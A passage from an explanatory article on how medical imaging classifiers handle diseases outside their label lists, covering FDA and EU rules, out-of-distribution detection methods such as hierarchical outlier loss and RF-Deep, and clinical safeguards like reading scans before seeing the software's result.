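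Similarly, the THEIA algorithm, tested in New Zealand's diabetic screening programme, flagged three patients with a blocked retinal vein as having significant retinopathy. *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the trial report, lists the system's inability to reliably identify other eye diseases as its main limitation. It also cites an analysis of Auckland's screening records, which concluded that only three other conditions were important enough to look for systematically: severe damage from high blood pressure, blocked retinal veins and macular degeneration. The researchers expect THEIA to flag severe damage from high blood pressure and many advanced cases of macular degeneration. In a programme like that, unseen diseases may do less harm than their frequency suggests.

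### Where no human looks

The clinical risk changes when no clinician reviews the image. IDx-DR, a retinal screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2018, was the first to give a screening decision without one. The software checks the image quality, then recommends either referring the patient to an eye care professional or rescreening in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that three such systems now have FDA clearance.

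A patient with optic atrophy and no sign of diabetic damage could easily get the second result. The FDA's conditions for IDx-DR address this through separate eye examinations. R&D World reports that patients still need a complete examination at 40, at 60 and whenever they have symptoms such as blurred vision. A 45-year-old with no symptoms who followed only that schedule could wait 15 years for the next one.

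Removing human review also makes foreign images more important. In the illustrative table, if nobody else ever noticed an error, foreign images would harm 0.5 patients per 100,000 images instead of 0.01, and unseen diseases would harm 140 instead of 56. Unseen diseases would then harm 280 times as many patients as foreign images, down from 5,600 times, because human reviewers would otherwise catch nearly all the foreign images.

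In a consumer app, the arrival rate of foreign images may also change, because nobody checks what users photograph. An app for moles might receive pictures of mouth sores, infected eyes or pets. If one picture in ten is foreign, the example gives 50 people harmed by foreign images and 140 by unseen diseases, which is less than three times as many. The figure of 50 is probably too high, since a user who photographs the carpet by accident will ignore the result, though someone with a cancerous mouth sore may not.

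Some apps have human backup. SkinVision, which Dutch health insurers have reimbursed since 2019, has a teledermatology team available for support, as The Hospitalist reports. The team can protect a user with an unseen cancer only if something prompts it to look at the image, and a low-risk rating may not prompt that review.

### What US and EU rules require

US rules mostly deal with unseen diseases by limiting what a device is for. The FDA's conditions state that IDx-DR should be used to detect only diabetic retinopathy, including the swelling it can cause at the centre of the retina. They also exclude patients with certain other eye conditions, such as a blocked retinal vein. These limits warn clinics, but a clinic can't exclude a patient for a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet.

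The FDA also sets special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device. An order of November 30, 2026 sets them for software that analyses video from a swallowed camera capsule. These controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

Broader US guidance is still unfinished. The FDA issued draft recommendations for AI-enabled devices in January 2025, and an FDA guidance agenda places the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority group. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm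 a wrong output could do. These criteria correspond closely to whether anyone else will notice an error and how severe it is, but they omit how often unseen diseases appear and how often the device accepts them.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Unseen diseases will come up during an X-ray classifier's intended use, because doctors order chest films without knowing what the films will show. Manufacturers must first reduce risks through design, then add protective measures such as alarms where appropriate, and finally warn users about the remaining risks. A detector is a protective measure, so a developer who could add an effective one would have trouble justifying a warning alone.

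The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, although these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Developers must tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, and design systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI output. Neither EU law sets a minimum share of unseen diseases that a device must catch.

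## What narrows the gap, and by how much

Without a legal minimum, the share of unseen diseases a device catches depends on what its developers do. The largest measured gains come from training on real diseases outside the classifier's list. Those diseases are then no longer unseen, so the important measure is how much detection improves for diseases left out of training.

### Training on real rare diseases

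Large image collections usually contain labeled conditions that are too rare to become their own classes. For their skin classifier, Guha Roy and colleagues split 199 such conditions into three non-overlapping groups: 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing. Common and rare cases came from the same collection of clinics, so a change of equipment is unlikely to explain the results.

An earlier method puts all the rare training cases into one extra class, called a reject bucket. That class has to cover tattoos, burns, insect bites and varicose veins, which have little in common except that they aren't on the list. The hierarchical outlier loss gives each rare condition its own output instead, and works as follows:

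1. The network turns a patient's photos (up to six) into features and averages them.
2. The last layer produces 94 outputs, one for each of the 26 common conditions and the 68 rare ones. Softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%.
3. A fine loss penalises the network for giving the correct condition a low probability.
4. A coarse loss adds up the probabilities within each group and penalises the network for giving the correct group, common or rare, a low total.

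Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sum_{k \in G(y)} p_k(x)$$

Here $y$ is the correct condition, $G(y)$ is the group it belongs to, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the coarse loss. For a new patient, the detector score is the total probability of the 68 rare conditions.

Chilblains are one of the 68. Suppose the network is given a photo of chilblains and assigns 20% probability to chilblains and 80% to common conditions. The fine and coarse losses are then both −log 0.2, or 1.61. If the network instead assigns 20% to chilblains, 40% to other rare conditions and 40% to common ones, the fine loss is still 1.61 but the coarse loss falls to 0.51. The coarse loss therefore rewards the network for classifying a condition as rare even when it can't identify which one it is.

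The network has no output for shingles, one of the 65 test conditions. It may give a shingles image no more than 3% for any single rare condition, but if all 68 rare conditions together get 60%, the detector score is high.

A developer could also train one step to separate common conditions from rare ones and a second to name the condition. Guha Roy and Ren (2022) report in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* that learning both tasks together worked better, because the first step could limit how well the second worked.

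The table compares versions of the same network on the 65 test conditions.

| Training and detector score | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No rare cases, Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| No rare cases, highest class probability | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Rare cases, trained towards equal probabilities | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| Rare cases in one reject bucket | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Rare cases in 68 classes, no coarse loss | 78.3% | 75.6% |
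| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 50.5% |

Most of the gain came from giving the rare cases classes of their own. Training the network to be unsure about every rare case, the best-known form of outlier exposure (third row), added less than a point of AUROC. The coarse loss added about one more point, which is no larger than the variation between training runs, but it also lowered FPR@95 from 73% to 66%. With too much weight on the coarse loss, the detector did worse than one that had seen no rare cases.

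Guha Roy and colleagues repeated the comparison with four kinds of pretraining. The hierarchical loss beat the reject bucket by 2 to 4 points of AUROC each time, but it lowered accuracy on common conditions by 2 to 5 points in three of the four cases.

#### More rare conditions, and more networks

Adding rare conditions to the training data kept improving detection of the other rare conditions.

| Rare conditions in training | Cases | AUROC |
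|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.1% |
| 17 | 230 | 73.1% |
| 34 | 483 | 77.4% |
| 51 | 768 | 78.7% |
| 68 | 1,111 | 79.4% |

Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau here and expect further conditions to help. This is uncertain, because the last 17 conditions added only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. The first 17 added little too, so a hospital with a few rare conditions on file would probably see less than the full reported gain. The number of conditions and the number of cases also rose together, so it is unclear which matters more.

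Combining five networks raised the AUROC to 83.0%. Guha Roy and colleagues trained 40 networks and used the tuning conditions to pick the five that worked best together. Three were first trained on a huge collection of everyday photos. The other two had also learned from unlabelled skin photos, by matching different pictures of the same patient. Five networks of the first kind reached 81.6%, so more than half of the improvement came from averaging and the rest from mixing the two kinds.

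### What the remaining errors mean for 1,000 patients

The combined system's FPR@95 is 61.4%. Guha Roy and colleagues don't state which group they count as positive, but it is probably the unseen conditions, because their score is the probability that a condition is rare and they describe AUROC as a measure of how well that score predicts outliers. The table shows both readings for 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have an unseen condition, which is close to the share in the full collection.

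| If the positives are | Unseen, flagged | Unseen, accepted | Common, flagged | Common, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen conditions | 190 | 10 | 491 | 309 |
| Common conditions | 77 | 123 | 40 | 760 |

On the more likely reading, the system has to send 681 of the 1,000 patients to a dermatologist to miss only 10 unseen conditions. Of those 681 patients, 491 have common conditions. Using plain confidence instead would raise that number to 650, so the improved training and extra networks spare 159 people an unnecessary referral.

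The two rows may well describe the same detector at two thresholds. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 83% implies an FPR@95 of about 62%, whichever group is treated as positive. On that assumption, an intermediate threshold that flags 160 patients with common conditions would catch about 139 of the 200 patients with unseen ones.

At the strict threshold, the detector is better at choosing patients for the classifier than at finding unusual ones. Of the 319 patients it accepts, 97% have a common condition, but only 28% of the 681 it flags have an unseen one.

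### A few examples of each disease

Most departments don't have 1,111 labelled cases of rare conditions. In *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023) asked how few would be enough. Their classifier uses optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which are cross-sectional scans of the retina, to separate healthy eyes from eyes with one of three forms of age-related macular degeneration: an intermediate stage, a wet form in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and an atrophic form in which retinal cells die.

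The unseen diseases were diabetic macular oedema, blocked retinal veins and Stargardt disease. The first two leave fluid in the retina, as the wet form of macular degeneration does. Stargardt disease is inherited and resembles the atrophic form.

Much of the improvement needed no examples. Scoring images by the network's highest class probability gave an AUROC of 69% on the three diseases. With the same network, cosine distance, which measures the angle between an image's features and the centre of the nearest known class, gave 85%. Mahalanobis distance, which also uses features, gave only 66%, so the gain depended on how distance was measured.

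Araújo and colleagues then added a reject bucket and trained it on a few scans of each disease. The table gives the AUROC for two scores from that network.

| Training scans per disease | Probability of the reject bucket | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 96.4% | 93.7% |

Training on eight scans of each of three diseases, 24 in all, was enough to reach an AUROC above 96% without reducing accuracy on the known classes. But the test used the same three diseases, so the result is useful to a department that knows which diseases will appear in its scans and can find a few examples of each.

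The gain didn't carry over between dissimilar diseases. Training on Stargardt disease alone changed detection of diabetic oedema by −3% to +3%, depending on the method and the number of scans. Training on diabetic oedema had equally little effect on detection of Stargardt disease. Araújo and colleagues' explanation is that the network learns to treat fluid as a sign of wet macular degeneration, because no other known class shows it. Scans of another disease with fluid can correct that mistake, but Stargardt scans can't because they contain no fluid. The Stargardt results rest on only 19 test scans, while the fluid diseases had more than 100 each.

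Training the reject bucket on unseen diseases also didn't make it good at catching foreign images. With four scans per disease, the bucket's probability detected the three diseases with an AUROC of 93.5%, but ordinary retinal photographs with only 67%. The bucket was trained to recognize three diseases on OCT scans, and photographs don't look like any of them. Cosine distance in the same network detected the photographs with an AUROC of 99%, so a developer who adds a reject bucket still needs a second score for foreign images.

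### RF-Deep on lung CT

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, found more carry-over. Their detector, RF-Deep, works with a network that outlines lung tumours on CT scans but often outlines something else with high confidence when a scan has no lung tumour. RF-Deep takes four cubes around the outlined areas and collects the network's features from them at five depths. A random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees trained on labelled examples of ordinary and OOD scans, then classifies the scan from those features. Because the cubes surround the suspicious area, the rest of the scan dilutes the evidence less than in a whole-image average.

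To test whether the forest's training carried over to a new OOD collection, the researchers trained it on three of their four collections and tested it on the fourth. The table compares its AUROCs with those of Mahalanobis distance on the same features.

| OOD scans | Mahalanobis, no examples | RF-Deep, trained on other types | RF-Deep, trained on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, pulmonary embolism | 87.3% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
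| Chest, Covid-19 negative | 84.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Abdomen, kidney cancer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Abdomen, healthy pancreas | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |

When its forest trained without scans of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries, RF-Deep kept a little under half of its gain on those scans. It kept about three quarters of its gain on the Covid-negative chest scans when it trained without those. The errors are still large. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the lung cancer scans, RF-Deep also accepted 26% of the embolism scans and 43% of the Covid-negative ones when it hadn't trained on that type. Training on extra cubes placed away from the outlined areas lowered these shares to 22% and 34%.

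With only 20 ordinary and 20 OOD scans for training, RF-Deep had an average AUROC above 90% and an average FPR@95 below 30%. But those averages include the two abdominal collections, which are foreign images and easy to detect, so its results on the chest scans alone were worse.

The carry-over may also be partly due to where the scans came from. All four OOD collections came from different sources than the lung cancer scans, so a forest trained on three of them can learn what is peculiar to the lung cancer collection, which will help with the fourth whatever disease it shows. Scans for pulmonary embolism also use contrast dye timed to reach the lung arteries, which changes the image even in a patient without a clot. The earliest layers, which helped most with the chest scans, can respond to either disease or equipment.

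RF-Deep examines the area the network outlines, so it could not assess the roughly 10% of OOD scans on which the network outlined nothing. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating an empty result as a warning, since every patient in their ordinary group had a confirmed tumour. That rule would flag nearly everyone in a screening programme, where most people have no tumour.

Together with the skin and retina results, this suggests that training examples help most with diseases that resemble them, and that covering a wide range of diseases requires examples of many conditions. Such examples can be hard to get. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava) describes collecting or synthesising a suitable outlier set for microscope slides as challenging and perhaps unfeasible.

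### Better pretraining

Oh and colleagues tested another remedy, starting from a network already trained on many medical images. They trained classifiers on microscope images of eight kinds of breast lesion, holding out two kinds at a time, so that known and unseen lesions came from the same dataset.

Without pretraining, the best of nine single-network detectors had an AUROC of 70%. After pretraining on 19 million unlabelled pathology images, the best detector reached between 81% and 86%, depending on the pretraining method. Part of this gain comes from a better classifier, whose accuracy on known lesions rose from 73% to about 95%.

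The benefit was hard to predict. QuiltNet, which had learned from pathology images and captions, reached only 66% with its best detector, while BiomedCLIP, whose training images included no slides with the standard pathology stain, reached 81%. Training first on ordinary photos worked poorly for one architecture on these lesions and well for another.

No detector did best on every test, but a score that combines the feature residual with the energy did best on average at finding unseen classes. It usually matched or beat an ensemble of four networks with a fraction of the computation. PRISM's subspace projection, described earlier, refines the same kind of residual.

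### Modelling ordinary images

Some methods learn only what ordinary images look like, so they need no outlier examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* takes this approach with the five-step detector described earlier. At each step, its network estimates the direction towards a cleaner image. The detector adds up these estimates, measures how they change from step to step, and checks whether the result is unusual compared with results for ordinary images. This takes 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a method that reconstructs the image.

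On the four collections used to test both methods, the new method averages an AUROC of 80.9% on held-out classes, and the best earlier method averages 79.8%. Their overall averages, 83% and 80%, differ more because the new method's average includes two additional collections. On images from other datasets, both methods score about 98%. The gain is therefore mainly in speed and convenience, since one network can serve several kinds of image.

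The choice of training images mattered more than the choice between the two methods. On blood cells, the detector's AUROC was 60% when its network was trained on everyday photos, 89% when trained on blood cells, and 90% when trained on a large set of tissue images. Training on all the colour collections combined gave only 78%, so adding more kinds of medical images doesn't reliably improve detection.

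### Why "normal or not" is an easier question

A detector for unseen diseases has to distinguish them from both healthy images and images of known diseases. Distinguishing only normal from abnormal images is easier, because known diseases then count as abnormal too.

Suppose a network scores how abnormal a film looks. Healthy films average 0, films with any disease average 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. The score separates films with an unseen disease from healthy films with an AUROC of 92%. If half of the known films show a known disease, the same score separates unseen from known films with an AUROC of 71%, the average of 92% and 50%. If all the known films show a disease, as in a classifier that chooses between enlarged heart and collapsed lung, the AUROC is 50%, no better than chance.

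Shi and colleagues tested both questions on chest X-rays. A model trained on no films with the six unseen diseases separated films showing only those diseases from healthy films with an AUROC of 93.7%. When the comparison group included known diseases, which is the harder question, the small classifier described earlier reached only about 87%, even though it had labelled examples of the unseen diseases. The two tests used different mixtures of films, so the 7-point difference is only a rough measure of how much easier the first question is.

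The easier question, whether a film is normal, can help classifiers with separate yes-or-no outputs. If a normal-or-not model rates a film as abnormal but all ten outputs are low, the film may show something outside the list, and the software can flag it. This rule could catch the patient with pneumothorax whose ten low probabilities would otherwise look like a healthy result. If the scores for healthy and sick patients follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 93.7% means catching about 70% of such patients while wrongly flagging 5% of healthy ones.

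The rule fails when the classifier gives a plausible wrong answer. If the classifier labels a film of a broken rib "enlarged heart", the film is abnormal and has a label, so the two results appear to agree. The same happens when a patient has both a known and an unseen disease. In a ward where almost every film is abnormal, a "normal or not" model is of little use outside this rule, because on its own it would flag nearly everyone.

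### Dropping the list of labels

General multimodal models take images and text as input and answer in free text, so they have no fixed list of diagnoses. Such a model can answer "pneumothorax" without a special output for it, so it does not have to choose from a list in which every answer is wrong.

Letting a model write its answer freely doesn't guarantee the right one. The disease is no longer excluded by a label list, but it still has few examples in the training data, which is a milder form of the same shortage. Guha Roy and colleagues cite earlier work on rare skin conditions in which rebalancing the classes and using methods designed for small samples brought no significant improvement, even though the training data included those conditions. In the photo tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best network missed few unfamiliar objects only when it had their correct names, which a model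 that writes freely has to produce itself.

Free text also makes the gaps harder to see. The developer of a ten-label classifier can give a hospital a list of the findings it covers, but a model that can name any disease comes with no such list, so a doctor can't tell from its instructions which diseases it handles badly.

Naming a disease and flagging it are also separate abilities. In the skin example, the strict detector flagged 190 of 200 patients with unseen conditions but named none of their conditions. Suppose a general model diagnosed 140 of the 200 correctly. That would help those patients more than a flag would, but the other 60 would get a wrong diagnosis, and nobody would have a reason to check it unless the model flagged it as uncertain. A test on rare diseases should therefore report how often the model's diagnosis is right and how often it flags a wrong diagnosis as uncertain.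 Dropping the label list can make diagnoses more accurate without improving the model's poor rate of flagging wrong ones.

### Safeguards that need no detector

Using a classifier only for a narrow indication reduces the number of unseen diseases that reach it. A clinic can select scans using information it already has, such as the reason for the scan. For example, a hospital could exclude films taken after an injury from a classifier for enlarged hearts, because those patients are more likely to have broken ribs.

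Suppose such rules cut the number of patients with unseen conditions in the skin example from 200 to 50 per 1,000. At the threshold that passes 95% of common conditions, missed patients would fall from 123 to 31 without any change to the detector. At the strict threshold, misses would fall from 10 to 2 or 3, but wrongly flagged patients with common conditions would rise from 491 to 583 because more of the 1,000 patients would have common conditions. Narrowing the indication therefore requires choosing a new threshold.

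The wording of the result can help too. Software that checks for ten findings can report "none of these ten findings" instead of "normal". This change is easy to make, though a hurried reader may still take the result to mean "normal".

The broadest safeguard is for a clinician to read every scan. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan recommend human oversight and testing on each hospital's own data, because no set of test scans can cover every disease. But the clinician has to look for findings beyond those the software reports, and the Nottingham mammography experiment suggests that seeing a tool's wrong result makes this harder. A hospital could ask clinicians to record their own findings before they see the software's result, so that it doesn't influence their first reading. They could then use the result to recheck the scan.

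Reading in this order removes most of the software's potential time savings. It also depends on readers keeping their skills, and Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan warn that relying on AI may erode them. A screening clinic that uses the software because it has no specialist can't apply this safeguard, so it has to depend on narrow indications and periodic full examinations.
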